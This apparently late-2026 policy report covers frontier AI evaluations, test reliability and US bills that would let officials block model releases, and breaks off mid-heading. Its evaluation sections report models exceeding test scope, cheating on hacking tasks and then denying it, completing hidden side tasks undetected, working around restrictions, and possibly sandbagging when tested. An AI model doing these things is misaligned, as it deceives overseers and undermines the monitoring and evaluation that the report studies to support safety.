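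Some risks would remain whichever rule a government chose. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a company's research methods and use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built or used one. A gate before internal use wouldn't prevent this, because it controls models, and the methods are already in the company's files.

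## What evaluators test, and what the results can show

Whether a gate comes before internal use or before release, someone has to test the model and interpret the results. CAISI does this in the United States, under agreements with five companies, according to Axios, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in Britain. Developers also test their own models, and Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house.

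### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show how an evaluation works. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, starts from two thresholds in the company's safety policy. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

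The testers needed access to more than one version of the model. Anthropic trains its finished models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have answered. The company therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot for the tests where refusals lowered the score. Its outside testers may get a version trained to refuse, one without that training, or both. They also need documentation, because a score means little unless they know which checkpoint produced it, which tools the model had and which safeguards were on.

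The AI Security Institute describes a method for choosing tests that it developed in its first year. Staff first identify the steps that could lead from a model's ability to real harm, then look for safe tasks that resemble those steps, because testing the harm itself would be dangerous. Automated tests cover many areas in a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend a week or two probing the model by hand, and in the most serious cases experts examine it for several weeks.

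Evaluators then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model extra training on the subject, get around its safeguards, or build software that lets it search the internet and try again after a mistake. They have to practise and score on separate tasks, or the result will be too high. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 generally had web search, research tools and a setting that let the model reason for longer.

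Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, AISI often uses another AI model as the grader, gives it a marking scheme that experts have written, and checks its marks against human ones. Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 each have a result that the company treats as notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
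| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past safety screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

These scores are less precise than they look. When Anthropic updated the software for the image questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. The company plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

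Experts also developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third chemist gave it 0.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. The company published these conclusions in the system card when it released the model.

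After a developer fixes a fault that testers found, someone has to test again. If the developer changed a filter outside the model, testers need to attack the filter again but don't need to measure the weights again. If the developer changed the weights, testers may need to do both. The retest should include attacks that the developer hasn't seen, because a developer can block every example in the testers' report without fixing the underlying weakness.

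### Hacking, loss of control, AI research and safeguards

Hacking tests are among the easiest to score, because a computer can check whether the model obtained a hidden piece of data. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small company with weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do with an unprotected model, not what an ordinary customer could do.

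AISI and CAISI have also jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how often a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each success rate is given with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in a limited number of attempts.

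To test for loss of control, evaluators check whether a model acts against its instructions and whether it could hide this. AISI's hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 unintentionally produced evidence on the first point. By Anthropic's count, the model went beyond the test in 21 percent of runs, but with only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. AISI has also tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. On concealment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

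Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in a test. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it checked. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tries, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

With 43 tries, testers have a 0.4 percent chance of seeing the behaviour. They would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance. Monitoring during everyday use can therefore find behaviour that a test beforehand would almost certainly miss.

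Automated AI research is harder to test from outside. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period, and whether a model could replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic answered no to both. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold.

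METR's central estimate is just below a doubling and its upper estimate is well above one, so the estimates don't settle the argument. A government evaluator with access only to the model couldn't settle it either, because the pace of a company's research also depends on its staff and computers. The evaluator would need to see the company's records.

In safeguard tests, evaluators look for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This result is more reassuring the harder the testers tried, since an attacker may have more time and better ideas.

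A filter can also be too strict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. The filters interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but some of the requests they caught were harmless. Anthropic had reduced these false alarms by the time it launched Fable 5.1. Any such adjustment could let harmful requests through, which is another reason to test again.

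### A trial with 153 novices

A model's score on virology questions doesn't show whether a novice could use its answers in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models, with safety filters off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

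The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

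Suppose a government had decided that a model was too dangerous if it doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial could not have shown whether the models of mid-2025 reached that threshold, because the range includes both no effect and a doubling. If the threshold had been a tripling, the trial would have been good evidence that the models fell below it. A government therefore needs to choose the threshold first and then pay for a study large enough to test it.

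This trial turned out to be too small. Its planners expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A more skilled user might have got much more help from the same models, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

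### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

CB-2 is even harder to test for, because nobody can safely run a trial in which people try to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November it decided the same about Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic relies partly on exercises in which teams use the model to solve a difficult but legitimate scientific problem. For Mythos 5.1, the problem was how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. The specialists scored slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist outscored one specialist on every measure.

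In the Mythos 5.2 results Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

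Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. The question is fair, because a company that doesn't choose that number beforehand can dismiss every modest rise as too small to matter, even if the rises add up to a large one.

Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Such a jump can come with a new model. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Testing Astra revealed the change, but Sol's score of zero had given no warning of it. Evaluators can get some warning by recording how much of a task a model completes, as Hong and colleagues did with their novices.

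The other kind of jump happens after release, when someone finds a new way around an existing model's weaknesses. Developers know their methods could miss a jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### How often a test would be wrong

A calculation with invented figures shows how much to trust a test. Suppose that 4 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

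Dangerous models flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

Harmless models flagged: 96 × 0.05 = 4.8

Share of flagged models that are dangerous: 3.6 / 8.4 = 43 percent

On average, the test flags 8.4 models and misses 0.4 dangerous ones. Most of the flagged models are harmless because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but not enough to justify a permanent ban. A pass is much more reliable. Of the 91.6 models that pass, about 1 in 229 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 25 before the test.

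The table shows how the result changes under other invented assumptions. The last row uses the training forecast's error rates from the earlier worked example.

| Method | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 3.6 | 4.8 | 43% | 0.4 |
| Weaker elicitation, so the test catches only 60% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 33% | 1.6 |
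| A second, equally good test must confirm each flag | 3.24 | 0.24 | 93% | 0.76 |
| A forecast before training (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25% | 0.8 |

A second test clears almost all the harmless models, but it also increases the number of dangerous models that get through. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both teams use the same weak prompts, the second test will repeat many of the first one's errors.

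### Why a dangerous model might pass

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason evaluations miss a model's capabilities. The AI Security Institute wrote in an early account that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out everything a determined user could. Of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only seven commit to full elicitation.

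The biology tests of Mythos 5.1 show how difficult this can be even for the developer. The experts mostly used the helpful-only version, which Anthropic thinks may have had worse scientific judgement than the finished model. Poor judgement was one of the company's reasons for deciding that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the finished model, so they were not just a product of the test, but the experts may have underestimated what the finished model could do.

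A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that this may be more common than it believes. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of deliberate underperformance, but a model that could hide an ability might also hide that it was doing so. Cheating can instead make a score too high, because the model finds the answers without doing the task.

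More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous, as AISI found when it gave its hacking agents the internet access a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access and the live monitoring that followed. These precautions were necessary, but a model may seem less dangerous than it is if it has less access in the test than an attacker would give it.

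A test result also becomes less reliable as people connect a model to new tools. Hong and colleagues found that the models in their trial often gave novices incorrect genetic sequences, but they note that newer AI systems made specifically for biology make significantly fewer of these errors. A chatbot that could call on such a system might be much more useful to a novice, even if its own weights hadn't changed.

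Evaluators also have too little time and too few staff. The novices' trial took eight weeks, almost twice the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 envisages, and the analysis took months more. When experts probe a model by hand, AISI usually tests each scenario only once. AISI had to pause its highest-risk hacking tests after the August incident. Several of its teams worked on security until it could resume most testing around the start of October. If British law had required those tests before release, developers would have had to wait for weeks, or the government would have had to allow some models to be released without them.

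### Which problems a training licence would share

Most of these limits would weaken a training licence too. Officials would forecast a new model's abilities partly from tests of older ones, so poor elicitation would make the forecast too low. Tests of checkpoints during training could also give misleading results if the model recognised them as tests. Officials would have to guess which tools people might connect to the model months later. They would also need evaluators to check each large run as well as the finished model.

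Sudden jumps in capability would be an even bigger problem for a licence than for a release gate. Evaluators could test GPT-6 Astra on the cyber range once it existed, but an official deciding whether to license its training would have had to predict its score from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero.

Some licence conditions, such as security rules and a fixed limit on compute, don't depend on these tests. Someone who expects tests to miss the worst dangers therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed limit. But the unreliability of tests is a poor argument for a licence that officials grant or refuse based on a forecast, because the forecast depends on the same tests.

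## Who can refuse a release, and by what standard

A test can stop a release only if someone has the power to act on the result. Several American bills would give that power to an official or a judge, but they differ on how dangerous a model must be and who has to prove it.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made proposals. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which sets out its procedures in detail.

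| Proposal | Who tests | What a new model needs before release | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | CAISI, with private assessors | An evaluation | The evaluator can't |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private assessors (IVOs) | A published report | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Registered private evaluators | No approval | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if the risk is severe and imminent |
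| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests, and compliance with government safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Official approval | The government, by withholding approval |

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills and describe only the SAFE draft as providing for model testing before internal use as well as before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

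None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from July. The earlier FRONTIER text would have stopped states from requiring approval to train or release a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. California, for example, could not have created its own training licence for that purpose, even if Congress never passed a federal one.

### How dangerous a model must be

The July House text of the FRONTIER Act contains two standards. IVOs would judge whether a developer had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could step in only if a catastrophic risk was "present or impending".

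The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, including a cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

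A model could fail the IVO's standard without meeting the Secretary's standard for stopping it. Suppose an IVO concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, but that any disaster is probably a year away. The IVO would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about them. The developer could be fined for not answering. The bill doesn't clearly require it to make the changes, though later regulations might. The Secretary could not stop the model until the danger was closer.

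Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order.

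An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had been advocating since June. But Amodei wrote in a June essay that the government should be able to block a model if tests showed an unacceptable risk. A risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent, so the draft bill seems much narrower than the essay.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, goes further and argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is possible, because the government can already put informal pressure on a company, as it did when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and a law that named one department, one procedure and a high threshold could make such pressure easier to resist. However, the draft would also create a power that no federal statute now provides, and a company would be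 in far more trouble for ignoring a court order than for ignoring a request.

Under the SAFE draft, officials would set safety standards that every covered model had to meet, even without an emergency. The draft also includes a separate emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, described this power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger".

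Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another approach in September, a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, but courts often decide what is reasonable only after someone has been harmed. Before a release, the government would therefore have to rely mainly on its power to block.

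### Who has to prove it

Many test results are inconclusive, so the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, couldn't settle whether AI doubled their chance of success. A result like that would allow release if the government had to prove the model dangerous, but prevent it if the developer had to prove the model safe.

The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government. If a developer challenges an emergency order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic's draft would also put the burden on the government, which would have to persuade a judge. In an approval system like MONITOR's, the burden normally falls on the company, which has to support its request for approval.

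The SAFE draft appears closer to an approval system. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems are widely used. If the final law follows that principle, a company with weak evidence that its model is safe would have to delay release, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

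Neither the government nor the developer should bear the burden of proof for every risk. A government might never be able to prove that a model could cause a pandemic, since nobody can safely run the experiment. But a developer can't prove that a model will never help a criminal, and an official who demanded that proof could refuse every model. A workable law would probably require the developer to show that it had done specified tests properly, then require the government to give reasons for refusing a model that passed them.

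### What happens when officials say nothing

An agency may also fail to decide because it has too few staff or doesn't want the blame, so the law needs a default outcome. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the release goes ahead without a decision, since the developer only has to publish a report by the time it releases the model. Under an approval system, the model waits unless the law sets a deadline after which the developer can proceed.

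OpenAI's plan raises the same problem, even though its evaluator can't veto a release. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the evaluation requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can evaluate 12:

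Models left over each year: 20 − 12 = 8

At 12 evaluations a year, 8 of the 20 models, or 40 percent, would reach the public without an evaluation if developers could release them once a deadline passed. If every model had to be evaluated before release, those 8 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new arrival would wait about eight months for its evaluation to begin. After two years the wait would be 16 months, and many of the models would be out of date by the time their evaluations began.

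Neither default makes up for too few evaluators. A short screening test could reduce the queue by clearing weaker models quickly. Lawmakers could also let the agency extend a deadline once, for a named model and with published reasons, so that a worrying result near the end of the period didn't lead to an automatic release. Or they could allow a limited preview, but not a general release, when the deadline passes. The agency would then lose less from a missed deadline, and the developer could begin to earn money from the model.

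### An emergency order, step by step

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most fully worked-out blocking procedure among these proposals. Under the July text, it would work as follows:

1. The Secretary learns of the danger, perhaps from an IVO, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
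3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold one and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model restricted, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order normally stays in force while the case continues.

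An order can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could let hospitals and banks use a model to find flaws in their own systems while denying access to new customers, or allow a general release only with certain safeguards in place. An order also covers fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by distilling the model into a new one. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

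The appeal is a limited check on the Secretary. The Secretary can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, and courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a constitutional claim. Judges could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. They wouldn't decide for themselves whether the model was dangerous. These limits make sense in an emergency, since few judges could assess a model's hacking skills in a week, but they could leave many of the Secretary's mistakes uncorrected.

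### Stopping a training run that needed no licence

The Secretary could use the same procedure to suspend a model's development. Under emergency orders, unlike licences, training continues unless an official has evidence of danger.

A training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations doesn't cross the bill's 10^26 threshold until halfway through, and before then the developer could argue that there is no frontier model for an order to cover. If a partly trained model escaped its controls before the run reached the threshold, officials might have no emergency power over it. Congress could fix this by including any run that a developer expects to cross the threshold.

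The bill also includes a requirement that slightly resembles a training permit. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. But the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, not what it plans to train, and the bill lists no grounds for refusing a complete statement.

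The threshold for an emergency order is high. In the July hacking incident at OpenAI, models broke into another company's systems, but the Secretary would still have had to find an imminent and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage before stopping the research prototype. The developer would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had occurred, because the bill's reporting duty covers any loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum damage.

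According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, officials could stop an obviously dangerous model but would have no routine tests to help them find one.

### One borderline model under three proposals

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model called Kestrel, which breaks into a simulated power company's network in 3 of 20 attempts with its safeguards off and in none of 20 with them on. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 5 to 36 percent without safeguards and from 0 to 16 percent with them.

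Experts estimate a 2 percent chance per year that someone will use Kestrel in an attack that does $3 billion of damage, while the model would bring $500 million of benefits a year. All these numbers are invented. The expected harm is:

0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million a year

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company publishes its report and releases Kestrel without waiting for anyone. The company's IVO compares $500 million of benefits with $60 million of expected harm and will probably be satisfied. A single attack would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but with a 2 percent annual chance, it is hard to call imminent. The Secretary would need more, such as evidence that a criminal group was already using Kestrel against a real power company.

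Anthropic's draft would probably lead to the same result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but this test result doesn't clearly show one. Even if the department was worried, a judge would want to know why 3 successes in a simulation meant that a disaster was close. The two proposals differ more in a real emergency. The other proposal would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to convince a judge first.

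Under the MONITOR Act, the company can't release Kestrel without approval. The official in charge might reasonably ask for 200 more attempts and better safeguards. That official also has a personal reason for caution, because the public would blame a regulator for a blackout but would hardly notice the benefits of a model it never received. A six-week delay would cost:

$500 million × 6/52 = about $58 million

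If the company used the six weeks to halve the risk, it would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year. The delay would be worth its cost only if Kestrel stayed in use for almost two years, which is a long time for a frontier model. If an attack would instead do $30 billion of damage, halving the risk would prevent $300 million a year, and the delay would pay for itself in about 10 weeks.

So whether the same six-week delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the attack might be, which the test score doesn't show. MONITOR gives officials time to find out, though they don't bear the burden of the delay themselves. The other two proposals allow a borderline model to be released and rely on someone noticing if the danger grows.

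### Models with published weights

The decision is harder if the company wants to publish Kestrel's weights. Anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, so evaluators would have to judge the model by its 3 successes and ignore the 20 failures with safeguards on. The company also couldn't take the weights back if someone later found a way to make the model succeed every time.

An emergency order issued after an open model's weights are published would come too late. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights. For an open model, a refusal is therefore likely to work only before publication, when the July text requires only a report.

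Supporters of open models can fairly object that requiring approval before release would burden open models the most. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with strict filters and relax them as it learns, so officials can approve it more easily. A developer that publishes weights has to satisfy officials in advance about every future use. Researchers and small businesses that want to inspect or modify a model would lose the most from a refusal.

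The best reply is that the heavier burden reflects a real difference in risk. A law could reduce the burden by separating the decision about hosted access from the decision about the weights. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers, and a few months later officials would decide whether the weights could be released, using evidence of how people had used the model. This would still be hard on a developer that couldn't afford to serve many customers.

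Refusing to release an American model does little for safety if a developer abroad has already published an equally capable one. The July text is unclear about whether the foreign model would affect the decision. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which might excuse an American developer when people can download a foreign model that gives the same help. But a separate exception for public information does not cover information available only from another foundation model.

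### Permission to publish

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. Courts have applied it to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code can be speech and ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged licensing rules for exporting encryption software. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

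It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would cover weights. Programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read 300 billion weights that way. A court might decide that weights are more like a machine than an essay. A developer could answer that researchers learn from published weights, and that a model exists largely to produce text. The argument seems stronger for publishing weights than for selling access to a model on the company's own servers, which looks more like an ordinary commercial service.

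If courts treated publication as speech, the procedure for blocking a release would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. It also required a judge to decide promptly. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting these requirements, because the government must go to a judge to block a model. MONITOR's approval requirement would be the most vulnerable to a challenge, though short deadlines and quick court review would help. The July FRONTIER Act would let a developer bring a constitutional claim immediately, but could otherwise delay court review of an order for up to 45 days.

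Requiring government approval before release could still be lawful despite these questions. Courts sometimes accept restrictions on speech to prevent very serious and immediate harm, and a narrow order against one dangerous model would be easier to defend than a permit requirement for all models. Lawmakers who want broad approval powers therefore have a reason to write the standard and the deadlines carefully.

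### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts and Anthropic's draft all rely on private assessors. A company that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results." This rules out a bonus for favorable results, but an evaluator that reports unfavorable results may still lose the next year's contract. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each contract would be a large part of an assessor's income.

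The July FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. IVOs must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. They send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The government can order another assessment to check the findings. It must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had warned about the problem. Congress would also receive a yearly report on how independent the market is.

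But the bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few companies might risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the bill leaves a careless IVO with little to fear except losing its licence. It might be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign the assessors, so that an IVO would have no customer to please.

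The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. The SAFE draft takes this approach and places government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would be well placed to spot undeclared models, but they might adopt the companies' views or hope for much better-paid jobs there, so a rule on moving between government and company jobs would be useful.

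Before introducing the MONITOR Act, Schiff praised a similar idea in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Private assessors could also play that role if the law controlled who chose and paid them.

### Delay for political reasons

Any official with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power to delay a safe one, perhaps because its developer criticised the president or a rival made a large donation. The July FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Secretary must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

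The bill limits this power by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and explain its basis. It also bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

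An administration could still hold back a model for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse. No court would review whether the evidence was good enough, because there would be no final order. A six-week delay could be a serious punishment for a company in a close race. The ban on other procedures covers only action on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could give another reason, or make a request that the company didn't dare refuse.

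An approval system is easier to abuse because officials can delay a model without issuing any order. American courts can tell an agency to act if it has waited unreasonably long, but a model might be obsolete before the case ended. A fixed deadline would help, as would a duty to publish the test results and the reasons for a refusal. A friendly administration could also approve a risky model too quickly. Published results would make that easier to see, although officials would have to remove details that could help an attacker.

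## Government gates in operation

None of the bills that would let American officials block a model had become law by early December 2026. The federal government has instead used agreements, an executive order, export controls and requests to companies. The EU and China have binding rules, and Britain tests models by agreement. In all four places, a developer can start a large training run without a permit.

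### American testing agreements

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Late that year, it and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers to share safety test results with the government, as CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, recalls. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, companies also had to report the training they were planning or carrying out and how they protected the weights, but officials had no power to refuse the training. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the testing agreements survived.

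On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release, often with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements.

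Forty evaluations is a lot for a small office, but it is hard to know what they achieved. The announcement doesn't separate tests done before release from later ones. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example of a model that a developer delayed or abandoned. Some of the evaluations were of leading models that were still unreleased, so CAISI sometimes tests a model while only its developer can use it, provided the developer offers it.

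### The order of June 2

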